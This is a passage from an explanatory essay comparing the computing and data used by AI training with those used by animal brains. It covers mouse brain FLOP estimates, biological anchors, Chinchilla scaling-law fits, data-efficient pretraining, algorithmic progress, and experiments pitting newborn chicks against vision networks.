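These figures estimate how much computing would be enough, and a more efficient program might need much less. Carlsmith compares the problem to studying an old steel bridge to estimate how many bricks a new bridge will take. A builder could learn from the old bridge that some number of bricks would be enough, but not whether fewer would do.

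### A mouse's life in FLOP

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly a thousandth of the human number. Rounding up to 100 million and assuming 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each gives 10^11 to 10^12 synapses. With Carlsmith's firing rates and costs per spike, the mouse's brain comes to between 10^10 and 10^14 FLOP per second. The middle of that range, counting in factors of ten, is 10^12, which is also Carlsmith's best guess for a human divided by a thousand. Moravec's figure for a "mouselike" robot, 10^11 instructions per second, falls inside the range too. (He meant such comparisons loosely: the same article gives a rat, whose brain is several times larger, half as much.)

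A laboratory mouse lives for about two years, or 63 million seconds. At 10^12 FLOP per second, its brain does the equivalent of about 6 × 10^19 FLOP over its lifetime.

Companies usually keep the corresponding number for their models secret. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and that many of the models used considerably less. One reader replied that the very largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

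So 10^26 is an upper limit for most of these models, though perhaps not all. The table compares it with the mouse, and the last row shows a much higher estimate.

| Assumption about the mouse's brain | FLOP per second | FLOP in two years | 10^26 divided by the mouse's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest synapses, slow firing, 1 FLOP per spike | 10^10 | 6 × 10^17 | 160 million |
| Middle of the range | 10^12 | 6 × 10^19 | 1.6 million |
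| Most synapses, fast firing, 100 FLOP per spike | 10^14 | 6 × 10^21 | 16,000 |
| Every neuron as costly as a deep network | 2 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0.8 |

The three ordinary estimates of the mouse's total span a factor of 10,000. Even by the highest, a model trained with a tenth of the ceiling used more than a thousand times as much computing as the mouse. The middle estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than a million to overturn the comparison.

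### Could single neurons be that complicated?

The last row of the table shows that an error this large is conceivable. In a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith discusses, the neuroscientist David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a very detailed computer model of a single large neuron from the cortex. The network needed seven layers, each 128 channels wide. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, whose effects last longer than those of other receptors and depend on the voltage around it. When they removed it from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

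Carlsmith calculates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second. If each of the mouse's 100 million neurons needed that much computing, the mouse would use slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in two years of life. Mouse and machine would then have used about the same amount of computing, and it would be no surprise if machines had yet to learn like mice.

There are good reasons to think this estimate is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could do the same job. Their network also had to predict the timing of each spike to the millisecond, a precision that the brain may not use. More than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs, unlike the large neuron in the study. A system can also take a lot of computing to predict without being useful as a computer. Forecasters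 need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, as Carlsmith notes, but they couldn't use the hurricane for the supercomputer's other work.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more computing than the usual estimates allow. Until someone succeeds, the last row is better treated as an upper limit than as a competing estimate. The same calculation gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second for a human brain, and Carlsmith thinks there is less than a one in ten chance that this much is needed.

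### What follows if machines passed the mouse long ago

By the ordinary estimates, computers matched the computing power of a mouse's brain years ago. Carlsmith lists a graphics processor, the V100, that cost around $10,000 and ran at about 10^14 FLOP per second, which matches the top of the mouse's range. It went on sale in 2017. Also in the 2010s, the computing used in training runs passed the middle estimate for a mouse's whole life. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network from 2015, took about 10^19 FLOP to train, somewhat below that estimate. The language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, some 5,000 times the mouse estimate.

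Neither crossing produced a machine that learns as a mouse does, so a lack of raw speed cannot be what held machines back. This counts against Moravec in particular. He expected robots with a mouse's computing power to adapt to their surroundings and to be trainable, and he thought engineers could build them in small steps, without great theories or insights. He recognized that someone would still have to write the programs, but he expected the programs to follow once the machines were fast enough. Processors with the power he named have been cheap for more than a decade.

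The comparison shows that a mouse's worth of computing is not sufficient for mouse-like learning. It doesn't show that more computing is useless, or that current training methods could not produce such learning, because nobody has seriously tried to train a system to learn like a mouse. The 10^26 FLOP went into language models, whose frozen weights rule out lifelong learning however much computing they use, so their failure to learn like mice is very weak evidence about what such training could achieve.

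A direct test would give a learning system a body, real or simulated, and a small world with food, danger and changing conditions. It would reward the system for coping over a lifetime and let its weights keep changing throughout. The brain would need a modest amount of computing, less than a millionth of 10^26 FLOP per simulated life at the middle estimate, although training would probably take many lives. Simulating the world could easily take more computing than the brain, because it includes smells, muscles and other animals. A real mouse doesn't have to compute any of that, and none of the estimates includes it.

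### Memory traffic

A more technical reply is that FLOP are the wrong measure. A processor can work only on numbers that have reached it, and a large network's weights must first be moved from memory. Carlsmith warns that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain models or in AI, and that his estimates assume enough memory and fast enough connections. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program had to recompute the anatomy at every step.

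The problem looks manageable at the scale of a mouse. Moravec allowed one byte for the strength of each synapse, which gives a mouse 100 billion to a trillion bytes. A computer that fetched each byte only when a spike arrived would read between 10^10 and 10^12 bytes per second, and a single leading AI chip can now read several times the higher figure. A less efficient program might visit every synapse a thousand times a second, with or without a spike, and so read between 10^14 and 10^15 bytes per second. That would take 20 to 200 chips, each reading five terabytes per second. The true number would be higher, because spikes go to scattered places in memory and chips read fastest in long unbroken stretches, but any large AI company could still afford it.

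Memory matters more if the aim is a machine that keeps learning. A company can serve many users from one copy of a frozen model, because each weight the chip fetches can be used for many conversations at once. If the weights changed with each user's experience, every user would need a separate copy, and the chip would have to fetch the weights for each one. Brains avoid this problem because the synapses that store what they have learned also do the computing. Today's computers are therefore better suited to running frozen models than to individual learning. This is a reason to expect better hardware to help, though more by improving how data moves than by speeding up arithmetic.

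### Evolution's share of the bill

The mouse's total so far covers only its own two years of life. A language model starts from random weights, and its 10^26 FLOP cover everything it learns, whereas a mouse is born with innate priors that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to find. Counting the computation it took to find those priors would change the comparison enormously.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, calculated totals for both ways of counting in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. Her lifetime anchor multiplies Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds,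 roughly the first 32 years of a person's life, to get 10^24 FLOP. Her evolution anchor adds up the activity of all the nervous systems that have ever existed, most of them in creatures as small as worms. At about 10^25 FLOP per second for roughly a billion years, the total is around 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra gave these two anchors little weight, 5% for the lifetime anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. Most of the rest went to intermediate estimates of how much computing it would take to train a network about the size of the brain with 2020 methods.

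For a mouse, the lifetime figure falls to 6 × 10^19 FLOP, but the evolution figure hardly changes, because mice and humans share about nine tenths of their evolutionary history. The largest training runs exceed the mouse's lifetime figure by a factor of about a million and fall short of the evolution figure by a factor of about 10^15. If a mouse's learning ability comes mainly from its own experience, machines have had more than enough compute, but if it comes mainly from evolution, they have had only a tiny fraction of what they need.

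Neither estimate is quite a fair guide to how much computing engineers would need. Evolution selected for any trait that helped animals leave descendants, including thick fur and resistance to parasites, rather than for learning ability in particular, and each death provided very little information to guide the search. An engineer training a network finds out at every step which way to move each weight. Engineers also have advantages that evolution lacked, such as a theory of computation, the products of earlier attempts and living brains to study. The search should therefore take them far less than 10^41 FLOP, though nobody knows how much less.

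However, 10^26 FLOP for one model excludes the computing used in earlier failed experiments and by the brains of the people who wrote the training text.

### Was evolution lucky?

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned whether the evolution anchor is a safe upper limit. Even if blind search found animal minds using 10^41 FLOP, another search of that size might not be enough. If minds evolve on only one in a billion billion suitable planets, the inhabitants of that planet would still see evolution succeed on what looked like its first attempt, but a full estimate would include the computation on all the planets where it failed. The bias that comes from seeing only the success is called an observation selection effect.

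Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids the bias and found some in animals outside our own ancestry, since people would exist to ask the question whether or not those animals were clever. Octopuses solve problems and learn quickly, but the last ancestor they share with us was probably a small wormlike creature that lived more than 500 million years ago. Crows and their relatives are another example, since their line split from that of mammals over 300 million years ago. If several lines independently evolved flexible learning from a simple nervous system, that step probably didn't depend on rare luck.

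This helps more with animal-like learning than with human intelligence, because no other line has produced anything like human science. But it doesn't help with the earliest steps. The first nervous systems evolved in our own line of descent, and the simplest kind of learning may have too. Snails can acquire taste aversions, but if they inherited the machinery for this from an ancestor they share with us, their ability shows only that the machinery was worth keeping. It may still have evolved in the first place by luck.

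Timing also suggests that getting from the first brains to ours did not take a long series of very improbable steps. If several such steps all happen before a deadline, they will on average be spread fairly evenly over the available time, however much they differ in difficulty. The Earth will have been habitable for several billion years in all, but only about half a billion separate the first brains from ours.

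How much of the objection remains depends partly on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. On one view, the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which there are many observers. Minds evolve easily on those theories, so the objection disappears. A rival view, the self-sampling assumption, doesn't favour theories just because they have more observers, so anyone who holds it has to rely on the evidence from octopuses and timing. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence removes the objection entirely on some views and weakens it on others.

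### Can biology supply a number at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other consumes. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to draw that kind of conclusion from operations per second. In his view, the compute a task requires depends on what people know about how to do it, and changes as they discover better methods. He thought Moravec's forecasts had failed for this reason and expected Cotra's to fail in the same way.

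The comparison with watts is a little unfair, because a machine's electrical power isn't closely related to which problems it can solve, whereas every program needs some minimum number of operations. Cotra had also allowed for better methods by assuming that the compute required would halve every two or three years. But Cotra applied this reduction to an initial estimate based on biology, and Yudkowsky objects to that initial estimate.

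Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied the same month. He largely conceded that biological anchors cannot pinpoint the year an ability will arrive, but he thought they could still set rough limits. His reason was that people have so many advantages over evolution that it would be surprising if they needed more compute than evolution had used.

Later events fit this division fairly well. The largest training runs passed Cotra's human lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP in 2022, but the resulting models still had frozen weights, so passing the anchor marked no particular milestone. Anthropic's account also supports Yudkowsky's view of what drives progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low training budgets and no longer regards compute as an adequate guide to what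 a model can do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the same explanation, though he added that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

If the usual estimates are roughly right, the mouse puts an upper bound of about 10^20 FLOP on the computing needed for a lifetime of flexible learning, given the right starting point, which fits in a genome. A company with 10^26 FLOP available could run a million such lifetimes to search for that starting point. Whether a million would be enough depends on how much the search can improve on evolution's, which we can't determine by counting synapses.

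## What improves when training compute grows

A company with 10^26 FLOP to spend is more likely to put them into its existing training method than into a million simulated mouse lives. For language models, researchers can say fairly exactly what it would get in return. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They then fitted a formula to the results:

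L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the error that pretraining reduces. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens, because e² is about 7.4. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since text can't be predicted perfectly. A and α determine how much a limited model size adds to the loss, and B and β do the same for limited data.

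*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the original constants by refitting the formula to 240 data points, recovered from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts.

| Constant | Role | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Refit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss that always remains | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | size of the model term | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | how fast the model term shrinks | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
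| B | size of the data term | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | how fast the data term shrinks | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The resulting constants implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per weight, but the team had used 20 for its own model, Chinchilla. The refit also gives about 20. The team had also used other methods to reach its main advice, which was to increase model size and data at the same rate, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice held up.

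To halve the data term, D^β has to double, so D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is about 6.7 with the refitted constants and 11.4 with the original ones. Cutting the term to a tenth takes about 540 times as much text, even with the refitted constants.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. The refitted formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. If its developers had run out of text, enlarging the model would have shrunk the second term towards zero but left the third at 0.0752.

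Larger models are somewhat more sample-efficient. An infinitely large model could reach Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of the text Chinchilla used. It would have no loss from limited model size, so the loss from limited data could rise from 0.0752 to 0.0752 + 0.0815 without changing the total. This sevenfold reduction is the most that increasing model size alone could achieve, and it is small next to the gap between Waymo's cars and learner drivers, which was more than 100,000 to one on a crude count.

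Even sevenfold may be an overestimate. The formula adds the two terms separately, which implies that a shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the shortage raised loss more in larger models (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact, and it mostly predicts new results better than Hoffmann's.

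### Using compute to save data

Hoffmann's formula assumes that a model is trained on each token once, but a developer with spare compute and no new text can use the existing text in other ways. The shortage of new text has become a practical problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

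Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They first tried the standard ways of using more compute, which are to train on the same text several times and to use a larger model. Past a certain point, both made models worse at predicting new text because they started to memorise the training text, a problem known as overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

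They then changed the method in three ways:

- They increased weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training and so makes it harder to memorise. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the standard method.
- They trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. This is called ensembling. In combination with larger models, it lowered the limit to 3.17.
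- They used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, and trained a single small model on that text and the original. This step, distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage in a model an eighth of its size.

The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That loss is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. To match the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text.

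Later work reports a larger gain. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, built an ensemble without training every member from scratch. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the text, and each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. After 256 passes through 100 million tokens they had 128 copies, and a standard baseline would need about 12 times as much text to match their weighted average. This baseline is different from Kim's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Extending training to 960 passes, almost four times the compute, raised the gain by only 8%, to 12.9 times.

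Training the 1.8-billion-weight model for 960 passes over its data takes about 10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token. That is more than ten times the middle estimate for all the computation a mouse's brain does in its lifetime.

Another approach is to make new text out of old. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a separate language model rewrote each document up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites to the training data was as effective as having 1.48 times as much text, and the gain then levelled off. The figure rose to 1.80 when the separate model instead inserted passages of reasoning into each document, making it one very long text. But the model that did the rewriting had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the apparent saving may come from outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues think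 this doesn't fully explain the saving, partly because more capable student models gained more from the rewrites.

It is unclear whether such gains will survive at the size of current models. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through a text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit drops quickly. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the limit depends on the model. They replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with

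D + ηD′,

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the worth of each compared with a fresh one. At first η is close to 1, but it falls as D′ grows, so the total approaches a ceiling. With 600 million weights and 20 fresh tokens for each, their fitted constants put this ceiling at about five times the original text, however often the model rereads it. For a model with 7 billion weights it would be only about two and a half times.

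Kim and colleagues are more hopeful because their curves suggest that the savings will persist with more text. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Qin and colleagues studied single models, while much of Kim's gain came from ensembles. But Kim and colleagues tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, and Qin and colleagues at most 600 million weights, both far below the scale at which companies train their best models.

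Extra compute can make up for some missing data, perhaps by a factor of ten in small experiments, but only if the method can use it.

### Lower error and new abilities

Most people who hope that growth will produce animal-like learning want more than falling loss. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that are often both called the scaling hypothesis. The weak scaling hypothesis is that error on new examples falls predictably as compute grows, along a curve like Hoffmann's. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls.

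Researchers can test the weak hypothesis by training a larger model and checking whether its loss falls on the curve. The hypothesis has passed some demanding tests. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from training runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute (Patel, 2023, *Will scaling work?*).

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can test the strong hypothesis in the same way, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Supporters can count any new skill in a larger model as a success, and if none appears, they can say that the next model will have one. Someone who expects lifelong learning to appear by itself in a sufficiently large model can always say that the next model will have it.

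Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that an ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how a test is scored, even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right half the time, and a test gives credit only when all five digits of the answer are correct. The model will score about 3%. If its accuracy per digit rises to 80%, it will score about 33%, and at 95% it will score about 77%.

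Some abilities that grew smoothly still matter a great deal. If a model can now add, it makes little difference to a user whether its arithmetic improved suddenly or gradually. Supporters of the strong hypothesis could easily make it testable by naming an ability, a test and a level of loss in advance. For example, they could predict that models below a certain loss will learn a new game in ten attempts and still be able to play it a week later.

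In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that loss is therefore a good measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These losses were measured on different test material from Chinchilla's, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared. The forecast specifies a range of loss, but "transformative" is too vague for readers to know what would count as evidence against it.

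Pachocki's figures refute the prediction that pretraining would soon stop improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes that pretraining is still improving. But the chart plots loss against dates, not compute, so it does not test the weak hypothesis. Better methods or data could have produced the acceleration just as easily as larger training runs.

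Loss also leaves out a lot. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It also does not capture lifelong learning, because it measures how well a model with frozen weights predicts text.

### Better methods for the same compute

Algorithmic progress means getting better performance from the same compute through better methods or data. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured it by tracking how much compute was needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, with 44 times less training compute. If chip efficiency had doubled every two years, as in the original form of Moore's law, it would have improved only 11-fold over the same seven years.

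Such estimates depend on the level of performance that researchers choose. Early methods can reach an easy level with a bit more compute, so the newer methods don't look much better. If the level is too hard for early methods to reach with any practical amount of compute, better methods seem to explain almost all of the improvement. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes this problem, and adds that some new methods are better mainly because they suit hardware that does many calculations at once, so their gains come from both the method and the hardware.

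Language models are harder to compare over time, because they soon score close to 100% on any given test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed many tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same ones. They then compared how much training compute equally able models had needed in different years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a statistical analysis can divide the total gain between software and compute.

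Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1/216 as much in three years, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main source of the recent growth in what models can do, and he credits them for Anthropic's low training budgets. He also says outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models took to train. If researchers use such overestimates for the newest models, they will attribute too much of the gain to compute, so algorithms may be improving faster than they think.

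Forecasts that ignore this kind of progress can be badly wrong. Patel's 2023 essay is a debate between two invented characters, a believer in scaling and a skeptic. The skeptic extends the curves of the time and concludes that training an AI good enough to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP and 100,000 times more text than exists. No company has come near 10^35 FLOP, but AI systems now produce new mathematics. The skeptic's reasoning was correct for a fixed method, but the method changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models improved almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

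All of these estimates are about compute, and a method that saves compute does not necessarily save data. With Chinchilla, for example, Hoffmann and colleagues improved on earlier practice partly by training a smaller model on more text. Developers have since gone much further in this direction because small models are cheaper to run, and Kim and colleagues mention models with 2,000 training tokens per weight. This counts as progress in efficiency, but it makes training less like animal learning.

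Patel's skeptic makes a second argument, which has held up better than the first. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system sees the night sky differently from then on, whereas a model trained on the idea once hardly changes. The idea has to appear in the training data many times, in different contexts, before it affects all of the model's output about planets. A sixfold yearly reduction in the compute needed would not change this unless some of the new methods were aimed at it.

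### Do many small improvements count as gradual?

If algorithms account for most of the improvement, people who think more computing power is enough can cite the trend because it is smooth, and people who think a different route is needed can cite it because it consists of new ideas.

The earlier test for a qualitative change, whether it puts a system on a new learning curve, needs refining because every algorithmic improvement does this to some extent. Read strictly, the test would count even a minor adjustment to weight decay as a change of kind. Hoffmann's formula suggests a better distinction. Some improvements lower B, the coefficient of the data term, which reduces the data a model needs by the same factor at every scale. An improvement that raised β, the exponent, would be more powerful because its advantage would grow with scale. Cutting the data term to a tenth now takes 540 times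 as much text, but it would take only 23 times as much if β were twice as large.

The savings in pretraining data seem to be of the first type. When Kim and colleagues fitted curves to their standard and improved methods, the exponents for data were all between 0.23 and 0.24. Each curve rests on only four amounts of text, so the fits could have missed a small difference, but they show no sign that the improved methods make loss fall faster as data grows.

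Small constant-factor reductions in data can still combine into a large one. If each new method cut the data needed by a factor of 1.5, ten would cut it by a factor of about 58, and 29 by more than 100,000. This works only if the reductions multiply, which they don't always do. Kim's team found in 2026 that rewritten documents still helped when combined with an ensemble, but training a model on its own output did not, perhaps because such training was already a hidden form of ensembling. Later reductions also tend to be harder to find.

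Brain evolution also combined growth with redesign. Patel's believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. In that respect, it is an ordinary primate brain scaled up. But rodent brains gain far fewer neurons as they get larger across species. Primates benefited so much from larger brains because they had first evolved a design that adds many neurons with size.

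Algorithmic progress seems best described as gradual, since no single step has to be a breakthrough. But someone has to find each step, and adding memory, speed or training to an unchanged system doesn't produce the same improvement. Compute also helps researchers find these steps, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The search for methods is limited in the same way as training, because both favour whatever researchers measure. If a team keeps only the changes that lower the loss, it would have no reason to keep a safe way to update the weights during use.

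### Growth does not make networks more like brains

Larger networks might become more like brains as they improve, because both have to solve the same problems. Vision is the best place to test this, since neuroscientists have recorded from much of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* reports on more than 600 networks of different sizes, trained on different numbers of images under controlled conditions. The researchers checked whether each network's internal activity resembled recordings from four areas of the primate visual pathway, and whether its choices matched those of primates.

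The match in behaviour kept improving as networks and datasets grew. The match with neural activity improved at first, especially for the higher visual areas, and then levelled off. This happened with every type of network and every set of images. Networks with more built-in structure needed less compute to reach a given match, but their match with neural activity still levelled off.

As training compute grew, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates after their internal workings had stopped doing so. This counts against the view that designers must copy the brain, because the brain's mechanism is evidently not the only one that works for recognising objects. The result also gives no support to the hope that more training compute will eventually reproduce the brain's mechanisms, including the ones animals learn with.

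However, the study compared networks that had already finished training. Two systems can agree on what is in a picture even if one needed a million labelled photographs to learn this and the other a few months of looking around. Researchers have to give both systems the same experience to find out how much of the difference in learning comes from their design and how much from their experience.

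## Animals and machines given the same amount of experience

Most animals have seen, heard and touched a great deal before anyone can test them, which makes their experience hard to match. Newborn chicks are an exception. They can walk and look after themselves from the first day, so a researcher can raise them alone and control nearly everything they see.

### Chicks that have seen only one object

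The psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one in a chamber where two of the walls were screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks grow attached to the first conspicuous thing they see, a process called imprinting, so in the second week Wood could test recognition by showing the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other. The chicks preferred the familiar object, even when it was shown from eleven ranges of angles they had never seen.

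Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave artificial networks a similar upbringing. The transformer is the network design behind most language models, and a vision transformer applies it to an image cut into small patches. It lacks the built-in assumption of convolutional networks that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The team rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera through it and recorded 80,000 images at ten per second. The network got no labels. It learned by treating images close together in time as belonging together, and training reduced this loss:

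loss = −ln [(e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ)].

Here s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the network's response to one image and its responses to the next two. The sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and the constant τ is 0.5. The loss is low when the network responds similarly to neighbouring images and differently to the rest, so it learns to pick out what stays the same while the view changes.

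The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output for labelled images of both objects. The transformers matched or beat the chicks on viewpoints that the classifier had not seen, although the smallest transformer did worse than the others. Convolutional networks did about 7% better than the transformers.

The network and the chick saw different numbers of images. At ten images a second, the network's 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of looking, while a chick that sleeps half the time sees about three million in its first week. But the network went through its images 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations, so which of the two had more experience depends on whether repeats count.

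The classifier is a bigger problem, because it was also trained on labelled pictures of the unfamiliar object, and the chicks had no such training. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, replaced it with a decoder that learned without labels from images of the familiar object alone. The decoder reconstructed the familiar object better than the unfamiliar one when paired with a convolutional network or with three of the four transformers. Networks that learned from the order of the images also tended to do worse on the same viewpoints as the chicks. However, the team also ran the original test on networks trained on head-camera video of adults going about their day, and these did about as well as networks trained on images from the chamber. A good score on that test therefore shows that a network has learned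 features useful for telling objects apart, but not that it recognises the object it was trained on.

Machines did much worse when they had to act on what they saw. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) compared them with 35 chicks that had spent five days with one object turning in front of one background. The chicks recognised the object against new backgrounds and from new angles. The machines were virtual chicks that moved around the chamber for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Their reward increased as the object filled more of their view. They learned to approach the object, but none passed the test. When the familiar object and an unfamiliar one had the same background, the simplest agents chose at random, so they had evidently learned the combination of object and background.

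This was reasonable to learn from still pictures, since the object and background had always appeared together. Movement could have separated them, because only the object turned. Chicks rely on slow, smooth movement when they learn to pick objects out of a scene, and they may hatch ready to use it. The virtual chicks also learned by a different method from the successful transformers and, unlike them, had no labelled classifier to make their choices, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference mattered.

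More recent work has extended the successes of passive networks. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, transformers reproduced the chicks' pattern of learning in an experiment with line drawings. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on footage of a single object. The trained transformers then sorted new objects by shape, while untrained ones sorted them by colour. They did not learn to sort by shape when the researchers restricted where the camera could look or move. The standard training also recoloured many images at random, which by itself teaches a network to ignore colour, but the researchers report that a simulated retina can provide similar variety.

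### A childhood of video

Researchers can't control everything a child sees, but they can collect video that resembles it. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), Emin Orhan estimated how much of this video a network would need to recognise objects as well as people do. He measured how performance rose with the amount of video and extended the trend. The estimate was far longer than a human lifetime, and longer still if the network also had to cope with altered pictures as robustly as people do.

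Orhan later repeated the exercise with a different design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. This time he increased network size, the amount of video and image resolution together, up to 633 million weights and 5,000 hours. He estimated that a network with 2.5 billion weights could reach roughly human accuracy on ImageNet after 20,000 hours of video at twice the resolution. A child awake for twelve hours a day has had 20,000 waking hours by the age of four and a half.

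The second estimate is better grounded, because a trend in data alone will look unpromising if the network is too small or its images too blurred for it to benefit from more data. But it still extrapolates to four times as much data as the largest run used. *HVM-1* (2024) gives another reason to be careful with such trends. Its video models, trained on nearly 5,000 hours of human-like footage, recognised actions significantly better than predicted by a trend line based on 200 hours from one child's head camera. The larger collection came from many people and places, so variety may have mattered as much as quantity.

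If Orhan's later estimate is right, ordinary networks can learn to name objects from about as much visual experience as a child gets. In the same hours, the child also learns much else that the estimate doesn't cover, including how to walk, talk and play.

### Mice and ten drops of water

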